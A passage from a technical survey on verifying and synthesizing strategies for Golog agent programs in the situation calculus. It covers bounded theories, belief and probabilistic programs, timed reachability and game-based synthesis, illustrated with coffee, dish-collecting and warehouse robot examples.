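After the robot selects Sue, the slot for p contains Sue and the remaining program is pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p), followed by the loop. This remaining program is the same for every person, as is node v1 in the characteristic graph. A step of πx. δ puts some object into the slot for x and takes the first step of δ. An action reads its arguments from the slots. As in Claßen and Lakemeyer's semantics, tests are not separate steps.

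Every program then has finitely many remaining programs. Without concurrency, their number grows linearly with the length of the program, and with concurrency it can grow exponentially. A slot may hold infinitely many people over the course of a run, but only one at a time. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the new semantics allows the same runs as the original.

Pick variables may range over objects but not over actions. The program for exogenous requests, originally written with a pick over actions, becomes loop πp. requestCoffee(p). Programs can still express as much as before, because a theory has finitely many kinds of action and a program can include a choice between them.

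### The finite system of a small program

Consider the program

```
πx. (inspect(x); remove(x))
```

Both actions are always possible. Inspecting an object changes nothing, and remove(x) takes x off the table. At the start, only the object c is on the table. The program may pick any object, but there are only two cases, c and everything else, for which d can stand:

| State | Remaining program | Slot for x | On the table | Next action |
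|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the whole program | any value | c | inspect(c) (to 2) or inspect(d) (to 3) |
| 2 | remove(x) | c | c | remove(c) (to 4) |
| 3 | remove(x) | d | c | remove(d) (to 5) |
| 4 | nothing | c | nothing | none |
| 5 | nothing | d | c | none |

The table becomes empty only if the program picks c. The published algorithm gets this wrong because it does not compare the slots. It merges a new state with an earlier one if they have the same remaining program and are isomorphic with respect to fluents and constants, as states 2 and 3 are. If the algorithm tries inspect(d) first, it creates state 3 and later makes inspect(c) lead there too, so the table can never become empty in the resulting system. If it tries inspect(c) first, only state 2 remains, and the table always becomes empty.

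This can be corrected by requiring the renaming to match the slots as well, so that it maps the value of x in one state to the value of x in the other. For states 2 and 3, the renaming would have to turn c into d, but then the table contents would no longer match. With n pick variables, the slots add at most n objects to a state, so the system stays finite. The theorem therefore holds with this correction: verifying μ-calculus requirements on ConGolog programs over bounded theories is decidable, even with incomplete initial axioms.

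The theorem covers only requirements in which no variable keeps its value over time, but an extra fluent can often make up for this. To express that every person who asks for coffee is eventually selected, let a further process πp. mark(p) run alongside the robot and the requests. It marks one arbitrary person, and the mark stays. Using Waiting(p) as before, the requirement becomes

```
AG ( ∃p. (Marked(p) ∧ Waiting(p))  ⊃  AF ¬∃p. (Marked(p) ∧ Waiting(p)) )
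```

The process can mark anybody at any time, so the formula covers every person even though none of its variables carries over from one state to the next.

### Recursion and concurrent iteration

De Giacomo and colleagues exclude recursive procedures and concurrent iteration because both can produce infinitely many remaining programs even without any data. If a recursive procedure P may either stop or do a; P; b, then after n calls the program still has to do b up to n times, and it needs a stack to keep count. Concurrent iteration runs any number of copies of a program concurrently. If each copy does a; b, any number of copies may have done a but not b.

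Ordinary loops cause no such growth, since only the current round and the loop itself remain to be executed. A fixed number of concurrent robots is also allowed. But a modeller cannot start a new process for each customer who arrives, and has to let a fixed number of processes serve the customers in turn.

### Turning the program into part of the theory

De Giacomo and colleagues compile a situation-determined program, in which the actions done so far determine what remains to be done, into the action theory. They add a fluent, PCEnv, which records the remaining program and the slots. An action is then possible only if its original precondition holds and the recorded program can execute it next. For the coffee robot, pickupCoffee is possible only if PCEnv records node v1 and the robot's hand is free. A requirement holds for the original program if and only if it holds for the new theory.

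Compilation helps when the program, rather than the theory, limits how many objects a fluent holds of. Suppose the dish robot's tray can hold any number of dishes, but the program always brings one dish to the kitchen before loading another. The original theory is unbounded because it allows any number of load actions in a row. In the compiled theory, an action is possible only when the program allows it, so OnRobot holds of at most one dish, and one can check this bound as described above.

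The program πx. wait picks an object and never uses it, so after wait, PCEnv would hold of infinitely many tuples, one for each value of x, and the compiled theory would be unbounded. Resetting a slot to a fixed value as soon as the remaining program no longer uses it prevents this.

For other programs, compilation can change the answer. The published counterexample is (a; a) | (a; b), where a makes P true and b makes it false. Consider the requirement

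```
⟨−⟩[−]P  ∧  ⟨−⟩[−]¬P
```

The requirement means that some first step guarantees that P is true after the second step, and some first step guarantees that P is false then. The program satisfies this requirement because only a remains after the left branch and only b remains after the right branch. However, both first steps are the action a and lead to the same situation, do(a, S0). In the compiled theory, PCEnv records both remaining programs for that situation, so either action may follow. The requirement then fails because neither P nor ¬P is certain.

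The situations reachable under the compiled theory are still exactly those the program can reach, so a safety requirement AG φ keeps its truth value if φ concerns only the situation. For other requirements, one can build the finite system directly, which works even if the program is not situation-determined.

### Ground actions or a bound?

The two approaches restrict different parts of the model:

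| | Ground actions | Bounded theory |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the program can act on | a fixed list | any object |
| Tuples for which a fluent holds | any number, even infinitely many | fewer than b |
| Effects of actions | context-free, local, acyclic or flat | any effects that respect the bound |
| Initial axioms | in two-variable logic or another suitable decidable logic | any first-order axioms that respect the bound |

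Each approach covers cases that the other does not. The action step, which spreads Reached along the edges of a network, fits none of the classes in the left column. In a network with at most 100 edges, it can reach at most 100 further objects, so the theory is bounded if few objects are reached at the start. A program with ground actions can stop all processes on a server, however many there are, whereas a bounded theory must limit their number.

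The dish robot's modeller has to decide whether the real office is better described by a fixed list of dishes that people can report and the robot can load, or by a maximum number of dishes that can be dirty at once.

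## Programs that sense, face chance or must meet deadlines

In the programs considered so far, every test gets the right answer. When the modelled robot tests for dirty dishes in r1, it takes the correct branch in every world that the initial axioms allow, even if it has never been to r1. Each action also has one certain outcome, and time is only the order of the actions. Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions, but verification is then guaranteed to give an answer only under further restrictions.

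### What is true and what the robot knows

De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2015), in *Progression and Verification of Situation Calculus Agents with Bounded Beliefs*, use a small example that amounts to a door which opens either inwards or outwards. The action push is possible if the door opens outwards, pull is possible if it opens inwards, and either action opens it. The axioms don't specify which way the door opens. One of the two actions is possible in every world, so the door can be opened. But an agent that knows only these axioms cannot infer which action is possible, so it cannot safely choose either.

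The runs considered so far are offline executions, in which an action only has to be possible in the actual world. In an online execution, the agent does an action only if its beliefs imply that the action is possible. Its beliefs are everything that follows from the action theory, and De Giacomo and colleagues assume they are true. In the door example, an offline execution opens the door, but no online execution does.

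Requirements on online executions use the expression holds(φ), which means that φ follows from what the agent believes. The operators ⟨−⟩ and [−] then refer only to actions that the agent knows to be possible.

Consider a factory with two robots. R1 can move heavy items and R2 can move fragile ones, but not the other way round. Item I3 is in the place Hold3 and is either heavy or fragile, but the agent does not know which. It can always order a move, but the order has no effect if the robot cannot handle the item or the destination is occupied. After R1 has tried to move I3 to the empty shipping dock, the first of these formulas is true and the second is false:

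```
holds(At(I3, Dock) ∨ At(I3, Hold3))
holds(At(I3, Dock)) ∨ holds(At(I3, Hold3))
```

Shipping requires an item at the dock, so the agent cannot ship anything yet. If R2 now tries the same move, I3 ends up at the dock in either case, and the agent knows it can ship. A plan like this, which works whatever the unknown facts are, is called conformant. The requirement EF holds(¬∃x, l. At(x, l)) means the agent can reach a point where it knows the factory is empty. It is true here, so verification can also establish that a conformant plan exists.

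### Bounded beliefs

To check such requirements automatically, one needs a finite description of what the agent believes after each action. Progression provides this description, but in general it requires second-order logic. De Giacomo and colleagues show that first-order logic is always enough if the action theory is bounded. The initial axioms are then equivalent to a finite list of alternatives, which one can update separately. Each alternative fixes all the fluents up to the identity of unnamed objects. The factory starts with two alternatives, one with I3 heavy and one with I3 fragile. R1's attempt puts I3 at the dock in the first and changes nothing in the second.

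The verification algorithm builds a transition system of belief states, each of which is such a list. It merges belief states that differ only by a renaming of objects, as is done for the ordinary states of a bounded theory, so only finitely many remain. Verification over online executions is therefore decidable for μ-calculus formulas built from holds(φ), as long as no variable keeps its value from one situation to the next.

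In 2013, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi had already obtained decidability for bounded epistemic theories, whose logic includes an operator for knowledge. That result requires a stricter bound than the later one. As De Giacomo and colleagues explain, it limits the number of tuples that the agent thinks may belong to a fluent, counted over all the worlds it considers possible, while the later result limits the number in each world separately. If the agent knows that exactly one item is at Hold3 but has no idea which, the later bound is satisfied because each possible world has one item there, but the earlier bound is violated because infinitely many items might be the one at Hold3.

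Online executions can omit exogenous actions that are possible, because they include only actions whose preconditions the agent knows to hold. In a variant of the factory, new items can arrive whenever the dock is empty. If I3 is fragile, R1's attempt fails, the dock stays empty, and a new item may arrive and block R2. But the agent does not know that the dock is empty, so the online executions leave this arrival out, and the plan with two attempts appears to work in every case. The restriction suits the agent's own actions, but a modeller should let exogenous actions occur whenever they are possible in the actual world, since they do not depend on what the agent knows.

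The 2015 result also leaves out sensing. The agent can ship I3, but it never finds out whether I3 was heavy, so EF (holds(Heavy(I3)) ∨ holds(¬Heavy(I3))) is false.

### Programs that test their own knowledge

Zarrieß and Claßen include sensing in their knowledge-based programs, which combine physical actions, sensing actions and tests of what the agent knows. If K φ means that the agent knows φ, a washing robot might run

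```
loop:
   if K Dirty(d1) then wash(d1)
   else if K ¬Dirty(d1) then wait
   else look(d1)
```

The action look(d1) changes nothing in the world but lets the robot learn whether d1 is dirty. Without the last branch, the robot could wait forever beside a dirty dish it has never looked at. If the program tested Dirty(d1) instead of K Dirty(d1), this error would not appear in the model, because the modelled robot would wash every dirty dish whether it had looked or not.

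A state of such a program has two parts, the actual world and the worlds that the agent considers possible. The actual world determines what the sensor reports, and the report rules out some of the possible worlds. Zarrieß and Claßen use an epistemic description logic for the tests and prove that verification is undecidable in general. They also give a procedure for a restricted fragment, with an upper bound on its complexity. Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, describe the setting as similar to that for ordinary Golog programs, with a decidable logic, no unrestricted picks and limits on action effects.

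### Actions that may fail

DTGolog, a decision-theoretic version of Golog, adds rewards and stochastic actions, whose outcome is a matter of chance. Claßen and Zarrieß, in *Decidable Verification of Decision-Theoretic GOLOG*, consider a robot that moves a box with a vase in it from shelf s1 to shelf s2:

```
MoveS(box, s1, s2)  =   Move(box, s1, s2)   with probability 0.9
                        Drop(box, s1)       with probability 0.1
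```

Each outcome is an ordinary action with its own effects. Dropping the box breaks everything fragile in it, unless it also contains bubble wrap. The program repeats MoveS until the vase is on s2 and unbroken. One requirement is

```
P≥0.95 [ F≤2 (On(vase, s2) ∧ ¬Broken(vase)) ]
```

F≤2 means "within two steps". P≥0.95 means that the runs with this property have a total probability of at least 0.95 under every policy, where a policy is a rule for making the choices that the program leaves open. The probability of success depends on the bubble wrap:

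| Attempts allowed | With bubble wrap | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| any number | 1 | 0.9 |

The requirement holds exactly when the box contains bubble wrap. The initial axioms are meant to leave open whether it does, so the requirement does not follow from the theory. A modeller who thinks that nine boxes in ten contain bubble wrap cannot use that figure here, because the requirement has to hold in every initial world.

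The published axioms rule out bubble wrap, since they imply that everything in the box is fragile and that bubble wrap is not. Replacing the first of these axioms with the statement that the vase is fragile and unbroken restores both cases.

The method extends the construction for acyclic theories. Each type of initial world gives a finite Markov decision process, a transition system in which the agent chooses an action and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or STORM then computes the probabilities. Verification is decidable under the same conditions as before, provided each stochastic action also has finitely many outcomes with constant probabilities.

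Requirements can also concern the expected reward a program collects before reaching a goal. By definition, a run that never reaches the goal has infinite reward. Without bubble wrap, a tenth of the runs never get an unbroken vase to s2, so the expected reward is infinite. Since a high expected reward can therefore result from failure, a modeller should also require that the program reaches the goal with probability 1.

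### Programs that act on degrees of belief

In DTGolog the policy can depend on the full state of the world, but a real robot often has only an estimate of that state. Belief programs, which Belle and Levesque introduced in 2015, therefore test the agent's degrees of belief, and they allow any action or sensor reading to be noisy.

In an example by Liu and Lakemeyer, a robot on a line looks for coffee, which is at position 2. Its own position is h, and B(φ) is its degree of belief in φ:

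```
while B(h = 2) < 1 do
   while Conf(h, 0.5) ≤ 0.5 do sencfe;
   east(1)
```

Conf(h, 0.5) is the robot's degree of belief that h is within 0.5 of its expected value. The action east(1) moves the robot one unit or not at all, each with probability ½, and the robot cannot tell which. The sensing action sencfe reports coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2, 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, and 0 elsewhere, but the robot believes its sensor is perfect.

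One requirement is that the robot becomes certain of having reached the coffee within two steps, with probability at least 0.05:

```
P≥0.05 [ F≤2 B(h = 2) = 1 ]
```

Suppose the robot starts at position 0 and considers positions 0 and 1 equally likely. Its beliefs then develop as follows if the sensor reports coffee:

| | B(h = 0) | B(h = 1) | B(h = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | ½ | ½ | 0 |
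| after east(1) | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| after sencfe reports coffee | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The report has probability 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05, since the robot must actually have moved to position 1 and the sensor must then err. This just meets the bound. But in every such run the robot is at position 1 and only believes that it is at the coffee. Liu and Lakemeyer's requirements can refer only to beliefs, so they cannot express that the robot has actually arrived. If the robot's model of its sensor may be wrong, a modeller should therefore not treat a proof about the robot's beliefs as a proof about the world.

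The requirement as a whole fails because the initial axiom, h ≤ 0, allows the robot to start at −1 or further left. From there, it cannot get close enough to the coffee in one move for the sensor to report anything.

The example also works only if the definition of Conf treats a position exactly 0.5 from the expected position as "within 0.5". At the start, the expected position is 0.5, and both positions are that far from it. Liu and Lakemeyer's informal definition includes this case, but their formal definition uses a strict inequality, under which the robot would use its sensor forever and never move.

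### Undecidable even with context-free effects

The decidability result for ordinary programs with context-free effects and ground actions does not carry over to belief programs. Liu and Lakemeyer prove this using probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and change state at random whenever they read a letter, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. No algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether some sequence of letters leads to an accepting state with at least a given probability ξ.

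A belief program can simulate the automaton with one fluent for the current state and one action for each letter. The agent cannot observe the outcomes, so its degree of belief in each state equals the automaton's probability of being in that state. The program repeatedly executes any one of these actions until the agent's degree of belief that the state is accepting reaches ξ. Deciding whether some policy can end this loop would therefore solve the undecidable problem. The effects are context-free because each outcome of an action sets the fluent to a fixed new state, and only the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the current state.

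The published proof uses P>0 to express "some policy can end the loop", but P>0 by definition requires a positive probability under every policy. Replacing it with ¬P=0 corrects the proof.

Fixing the probabilities does not help if effects may be local, since an effect can then depend on the current state instead:

| Probabilities of outcomes | Effects | Is verification decidable? |
|---|---|---|
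| may depend on the state | context-free | no |
| fixed | local | no |
| fixed | context-free | open |

The open case has limited use for robots because it excludes sensing. A sensor is informative only if the probability of its readings depends on the state.

Liu and Lakemeyer make verification decidable by restricting the requirement instead of the effects. If every "until" has a step limit k, and no P occurs inside another, only action sequences of length at most k matter. There are finitely many, because actions and sensors have finitely many outcomes and the program contains no picks. One can then sort the initial worlds into types, as for ordinary programs, and run a model checker for each type. The coffee example has three types, for starting positions 0, −1 and anything further left. The fluents here have no arguments, so the robot can have beliefs about its position but not about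 an unlimited number of dishes.

For a robot that runs forever, such a proof covers only the first k steps. It can show that a collision is unlikely during the first 20 actions, but a requirement about the whole run is outside the decidable case.

### Searching for a policy that breaks the bound

*Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for requirements without a step limit. It checks whether the probability of eventually reaching a goal stays below a given bound under every policy. The algorithm computes the highest probability that any policy can achieve within 0 steps, then within 1, 2 and so on. As in the symbolic search for ordinary programs, it works backwards from the goal and represents sets of states by formulas. If the probability exceeds the bound for some initial state that the axioms allow, the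 requirement is false. If no such state has been found by the last round, the algorithm returns "unknown".

Their test case is another coffee robot. It knows that it starts at position 0, its sensor is perfect, and east now moves it one unit with probability 0.8 and two units with probability 0.2. The program is

```
while B(h = 2) < 1 do (east | sencfe)
```

and the requirement is that the robot becomes certain of having reached the coffee with probability at most 0.1. No policy can achieve this within one step. Within two steps, the policy east, sencfe succeeds with probability 0.2, so the algorithm refutes the requirement.

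With more steps the robot can do better. If it moves twice before using the sensor, it succeeds with probability 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64. With four steps it can move and use the sensor, then do both again if it is at position 1, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.84. A longer policy can't improve on this, because after two moves the robot has either been at position 2 or passed it. The algorithm can refute any bound below 0.84 within four steps, but it can never confirm a bound of 0.9, even though that bound is true.

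Liu and colleagues tested two versions on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The second simplifies formulas to save space. The table gives the number of symbolic value tables that each version had to keep, and its running time:

| Steps | Tables, basic version | Time | Tables, simplifying version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.04 s | 6 | 6 s |
| 3 | 42 | 0.05 s | 22 | 42 s |
| 4 | 1,806 | 0.5 s | 132 | 328 s |

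The column headings in the published table are reversed relative to the accompanying text. Both versions ran out of memory at five steps on a program with one loop and two actions. The method can therefore find short violations in very small programs, but it is far from practical for a delivery robot.

### Why real time threatens decidability

A deadline such as "coffee within five minutes" requires a model of time. The usual approach in the situation calculus gives every action a real number as its time of occurrence. Hofmann, Schupp and Lakemeyer (2026), in *Decidable Reasoning About Time in Finite-Domain Situation Calculus Theories*, examine what this does to reachability, the question whether some reachable situation satisfies a given formula. With finitely many objects and no time, reachability is easy to decide. Adding time makes it undecidable in three different settings:

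- If fluents can have real numbers as values and the axioms can do arithmetic with them, two such fluents can serve as the counters of a two-counter machine.
- An upper limit of 2 on these values does not help. A fluent can represent the counter value u by the number 2^(1−u), so that 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, ½ and ¼. Adding 1 to the counter halves the number, subtracting 1 doubles it, and the counter is zero if the number is 2.
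- Without any real-valued fluents, the time since a process started still works like a clock. The axioms can then add the values of two clocks and test whether the sum is 1. Earlier work had shown that such tests make reachability undecidable for timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks.

In all three cases, arithmetic on time values causes the problem. Hofmann and colleagues therefore restrict the use of these values in a theory. Time passes only through the action wait(t), which advances all clocks by the same amount t. Any other action either leaves a clock unchanged or resets it to zero. Conditions may compare a clock with a natural number, but not with another clock.

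Infinitely many clock values then fall into finitely many regions. If 2 is the largest number in any comparison, a single clock has six regions: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and above 2. With several clocks, one also has to record the order of their fractional parts, because it determines which clock reaches a whole number first. For example, if two clocks show 0.3 and 1.7, the second reaches 2 before the first reaches 1, but if they show 0.7 and 1.3, the first reaches 1 before the second reaches 2.

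Situations that agree on all fluents and on the clock regions allow the same future behaviour, apart from the exact waiting times. The algorithm merges them and tries only one waiting time for each region that the clocks can enter next. This gives a finite transition system, so reachability is decidable. Besides the limits on clocks, the method also requires a fixed, finite list of objects and a completely specified initial state.

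### What the clocks can and cannot check

In the example by Hofmann and colleagues, a robot brews coffee and pours it into two mugs, only the first of which should get strong coffee. Brewing takes at least one unit of time, and the coffee is strong after two. The algorithm can show that the robot cannot make strong coffee within one time unit. It can also find a way to fill both mugs correctly, by brewing strong coffee directly in the first mug while weaker coffee brews in the pot. The axioms allow brewing in any object, so a modeller with an ordinary coffee machine would have to add a precondition to rule this out.

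The same method works for Golog programs that should terminate, where the task is to find a sequence of actions and waiting times that completes the program. For a program that brews one pot and fills both mugs, the algorithm finds a solution with a wait of two units. If the program ends with a test that only the first mug contains strong coffee, no solution exists, because both mugs get their coffee from the same pot.

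These results concern whether a deadline can be met, not whether it always is. Suppose a clock starts when Sue asks for coffee, and she must never wait more than five minutes. This requirement is violated if a situation is reachable in which Sue is still waiting and her clock shows more than 5. In a clocked theory, wait(t) is possible at any time and for any t, so nothing forces the robot to act in time, and such a situation is always reachable once Sue has asked. One can still check whether the robot has some way to serve her within five minutes, assuming that it controls all actions, including the waiting.

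These results also do not cover liveness requirements on endless runs, or theories with unnamed or infinitely many objects. For now, a modeller who needs deadlines is therefore limited to a finite set of named objects. Hofmann and colleagues suggest combining their clocks with bounded theories or two-variable logic, but leave this to future work.

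## If the property fails: finding choices that make it hold

The dish robot can leave d1 in r1 forever because its program allows it to pick r2 on every round. The program leaves this choice open, so something has to make it when the robot runs. One can therefore keep the program and look for a strategy, which is a rule for making the open choices so that the requirement holds. Computing a strategy is called synthesis.

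A strategy for the robot has to work whatever the environment does, so synthesis amounts to solving a game between the two. The robot controls its picks, its branches and how many times it repeats an open loop, while the environment controls the requests and, in the worst case, which process acts next. Finding one good run is not enough, because the environment's choices on that run may be favourable. For example, if nobody ever reports a dish, even a robot that always picks r2 keeps the office clean.

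### What a player can force

In 2010, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce, in *Situation Calculus-based Programs for Representing and Reasoning about Game Structures*, turned the backward search into a search for strategies. They assume that only one player can move at any point. The backward step then depends on which player that is:

```
FORCE(P):   the robot moves next, and some possible step leads into P;
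            or the environment moves next, some step is possible,
            and every possible step leads into P
```

Putting FORCE in place of the ordinary step gives the following patterns:

| Fixpoint formula | What the robot can force |
|---|---|
| μZ. φ ∨ FORCE(Z) | φ holds at some point |
| νZ. φ ∧ FORCE(Z) | φ always holds |
| νZ. μY. (φ ∧ FORCE(Z)) ∨ FORCE(Y) | φ holds infinitely often |

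In the last row, the inner fixpoint ensures that the robot can reach a point where φ holds, and the outer one ensures that it can do so again from there.

One published example is tic-tac-toe. Neither player can force a win from the empty board, but X can if it takes the centre and O replies in the middle of the top row. The published axiom for the board needs a correction, because under it a cell still counts as blank after a player marks it. Without the correction, both players could mark the same cell, and X could always force a win.

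The language GameGolog assigns an owner to every open choice in a program and records each choice as an extra action. As before, the search attaches formulas to the nodes of the characteristic graph, but each node's formula now depends on which player owns the node. If the search ends, its result is exact. The search is guaranteed to end if the fluents have no arguments, but not in general.

In another example, a child repeatedly chooses between asking for candy and sleeping until the mother accepts a request. If the mother can always refuse, the child cannot force her to accept. If her program obliges her to accept any request that follows a refusal, the child can succeed by asking twice. In a third version, this obligation applies only if the mother is not "insensitive", and the axioms do not specify whether she is. The child can then force her to accept if and only if she is not insensitive.

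The published program also lets the environment decide whose turn it is. The mother could therefore let the child act forever and never answer, so the positive results need an extra rule that she must answer each request before the child acts again.

A player may be able to force each part of a requirement but not all of them together. A robot with enough charge for only one trip can force a visit to r1 and can force a visit to r2, but it cannot force both. De Giacomo and colleagues overlook this in an example where a scheduler assigns requests for music to different services. Their formula states separately that the scheduler can avoid errors and that it can get each request served, but doing each may require different choices.

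### A strategy for the dish robot

Suppose the dish robot starts with an empty tray in a clean office with two rooms, and that there are two dishes. For each dish x and room y, we require that the dish eventually leaves the room whenever it is dirty there:

```
A G (DirtyDish(x, y) ⊃ F ¬DirtyDish(x, y))
```

No strategy can guarantee this in the original model, where people can report dishes at any time and the robot may never get a turn. Assuming that the robot acts infinitely often is not enough. The environment can report d1 in r1 and d2 in r2. If the robot never visits r1, d1 stays there. If it does visit r1, the environment can report d1 there again after every load, before the robot's next action. The program keeps the robot in a room as long as a dish there is dirty, so the robot never leaves r1 and d2 stays in r2.

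We therefore assume that nobody can use a dish again until the robot has unloaded it in the kitchen:

```
Poss(requestDDR(x, y), s)  ≡  ¬OnRobot(x, s) ∧ ¬∃z. DirtyDish(x, z, s)
```

At most two reports can then arrive in a row, so the robot gets its turns without a separate fairness assumption. The following strategy now works:

1. In the kitchen, unload a dish that is on the tray.
2. Visit r1 and r2 alternately.
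3. In a room, load a dish that is dirty there.

The longest delay occurs when somebody reports d1 in r1 just after the robot has returned from there with d2. The robot unloads d2, somebody reports it in r2, and the robot fetches and unloads it again. Somebody then reports d2 in r1, where the robot may load it before d1. If it does, it loads d1 at the tenth action after d1 was reported.

The strategy has to depend on which room the robot visited last. A rule that uses only the current values of the fluents fails when the tray is empty, d1 is dirty in r1 and d2 is dirty in r2. If the rule sends the robot to r1, the robot collects and unloads d1, and somebody can then report d1 in r1 again. The fluents then have the same values as before, so the robot returns to r1. If this keeps happening, it never collects d2. If the rule sends the robot to r2 instead, the same can happen to d1. The programmer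 can make the robot alternate between the rooms by replacing the pick with a visit to r1 followed by one to r2, and can then verify all runs of the new program.

### Why finite runs are easier to satisfy

Hofmann and Claßen (2025), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, compute strategies automatically for a similar dish robot. They write requirements in LTLf, which has the same operators as LTL but describes finite runs. Their requirement for the robot is

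```
F G ¬∃x, y. DirtyDish(x, y)
```

At the last point of a finite run, G φ means only that φ holds there. The whole formula therefore means that no dish is dirty at the end. Other requirements reduce to the same condition on finite runs, although they differ on endless ones:

| Requirement | On a finite run | On an endless run |
|---|---|---|
| F G "no dish is dirty" | the office is clean at the end | from some point on, no dish is ever dirty |
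| G F "no dish is dirty" | the office is clean at the end | the whole office is clean infinitely often |
| for every x and y: G (DirtyDish(x, y) ⊃ F ¬DirtyDish(x, y)) | the office is clean at the end | every dirty dish eventually leaves its room |

The strategy above satisfies the third requirement on endless runs but not the other two. Once one dish is dirty in each room, people can report each dish again as soon as the robot has unloaded it. The robot collects every dish, but the office is never completely clean.

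Hofmann and Claßen avoid this situation by letting each dish become dirty only once. More generally, they assume that the environment eventually stops acting, and they don't apply the requirement to endless runs. On an endless run, their strategies must still repeatedly reach points where the program may stop and the robot plans no further action.

This suits a robot with a finite job, but not one that must keep collecting dishes while new ones arrive. In principle, one could combine the same finite abstraction with an automaton for endless runs and solve the resulting infinite game. The fixpoint formulas from 2010 can already express such goals, but the search for them may never end.

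### Building and solving the game

Hofmann and Claßen's method always terminates for acyclic theories in C2 with ground actions. Verification is also decidable for these theories. The method divides the actions into the robot's and the environment's. At each point, a strategy permits a set of possible actions, which must include every action the environment can take. The environment then chooses one action from this set, so it can act many times before the robot gets a turn.

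A state of the game contains the type of the initial world, the accumulated effects and the remaining program, as in the finite abstraction used for verification. It also records what the rest of the run must satisfy. Many LTLf tools first translate the whole formula into an automaton. Hofmann and Claßen instead split the formula at each step into a condition on the current state and an obligation for the rest of the run:

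```
F G φ  =  G φ ∨ X F G φ
G φ    =  φ ∧ (the run ends here ∨ X G φ)
```

If φ means that no dish is dirty, a dirty dish now leaves only the obligation X F G φ. If every dish is clean, the run may end here or continue with G φ or F G φ still to be satisfied. Only finitely many such obligations can arise, so the game is finite.

The robot wins if every run that ends does so at a point where the program may stop and the requirement is satisfied. But the environment may be able to act again from such a point and make the robot lose. The algorithm therefore guesses a set of suitable end states and works backwards to find the states from which the robot can force the run into this set. It then checks that these include all initial states, and that the robot can force the run back into the set if the environment acts again from one of the end states. If the check fails, the algorithm tries another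 set. In the worst case it tries every set, and the number of sets is exponential in the number of possible end states.

A modeller should also check whether the computed strategy ever waits for the environment. The definition lets a strategy permit only environment actions even where the program is not allowed to stop. The robot could stand in r1 until somebody uses the next dish. If nobody does, it waits forever, but this does not count as a failure under the definition because the run never reaches a permitted end.

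### How large a game the method can solve

Hofmann and Claßen tested their method on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Their second domain is a warehouse adapted from the DTGolog example in which a robot moves a box with fragile contents. In their version, the environment decides whether the robot drops a box, and the robot can put bubble wrap in the box first. Everything in box b1 must eventually be on shelf s2 and unbroken.

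| Domain | Size | States in the game | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes | 1 room, 1 dish | 22 | 2.6 s |
| Dishes | 2 rooms, 1 dish | 109 | 69 s |
| Dishes | 1 room, 2 dishes | 150 | 155 s |
| Dishes | 3 rooms, 1 dish | 483 | 1,886 s |
| Dishes | 2 rooms, 2 dishes | none reported | no result in 2 hours |
| Warehouse | 1 box | 162 | 12 s |
| Warehouse | 2 boxes | 7,584 | 13,329 s |
| Warehouse | 3 boxes | none reported | no result in 4 hours |

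An office with two dishes and two rooms, like the one in the example above, was already too large for the method. Adding a dish increases the difficulty more than adding a room does, because the program chooses dishes inside its inner loops. The warehouse is harder because its actions affect unnamed objects, which makes the formulas more complex. The method also goes through the boxes in every order, although the order does not matter. Hofmann and Claßen suggest detecting such symmetries in future work.

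### Actions with several outcomes

The environment may also decide how one of the robot's own actions turns out. In *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*, De Giacomo and Lespérance represent this by giving each action an extra argument for the environment's reaction. For example, the robot chooses fwd and the environment chooses e in fwd(e), which moves the robot forward one or two positions. If the robot's action is possible, at least one reaction must be possible too, so the environment cannot block the action.

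Suppose the robot starts at position 0 and has to reach position 3. It can move forward until it is at or beyond 3, then move back by one if it has reached 4. This works whatever the environment chooses, because every forward move advances the robot. If fwd could also leave the robot where it is, the environment could choose that outcome forever, and the robot could not guarantee reaching 3.

Treating chance as an opponent is stricter than assigning probabilities. With bubble wrap, the DTGolog robot eventually moves the vase safely with probability 1, because it can keep trying. If the environment is an opponent, it could make the robot drop the box every time, so a strategy exists only if the modeller limits how often the environment may choose failure.

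In 2026, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli applied this model to whole Golog programs in *Strategic Reasoning over Golog Programs in the Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*. The robot must force its program to finish successfully. They build a program graph, which resembles the characteristic graph, and then combine it with the action theory. The environment can have its own program, whereas Hofmann and Claßen use a single program for both players.

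In their example, a robot delivers coffee to several offices behind locked doors. It presses a button, and the environment decides which door opens. A counter limits how often each door can open. If there are three offices and the limit is four, the environment can open the doors of the first two at most eight times in total, so the third opens by the ninth press.

The published program gets stuck if the environment opens the door of an office that already has its coffee and no other office is ready for a delivery. After every press, it tests whether an open office still needs coffee, and it cannot continue if none does. Removing this test from the inner loop lets the robot press again, and the program still checks the office before each delivery.

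The search for a strategy works backwards from the configurations in which the program may stop. It may run forever, but if it ends, it gives the exact condition under which the robot can force success. The published formula for the backward step joins the condition for an action to be possible to the claim about its outcomes with "if … then", so an impossible action counts as a winning one. An implementer needs to join the two parts with "and" instead.

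*Reactive Synthesis for Golog Specifications in the Propositional Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) restricts the theory to fluents without arguments and a fully known initial state, which guarantees that its method terminates. For a fixed action theory, the running time grows linearly with the length of the program, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the theory. Within ten minutes per problem, the paper's tool, SYFT4GOLOG, could handle more than 30 dishes with nine rooms when the program fixed the order of the subtasks, but only six or seven dishes when the program left the order open.

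These figures show how much a programmer can gain by settling choices in advance where their order doesn't matter. They don't show that the tool solves Hofmann and Claßen's problem faster, because here all dishes are present from the start, nobody uses new ones during the run, and the environment decides only the outcome of unloading. As in the other work on finite runs, the robot only has to finish its job once.

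### What the robot has to know

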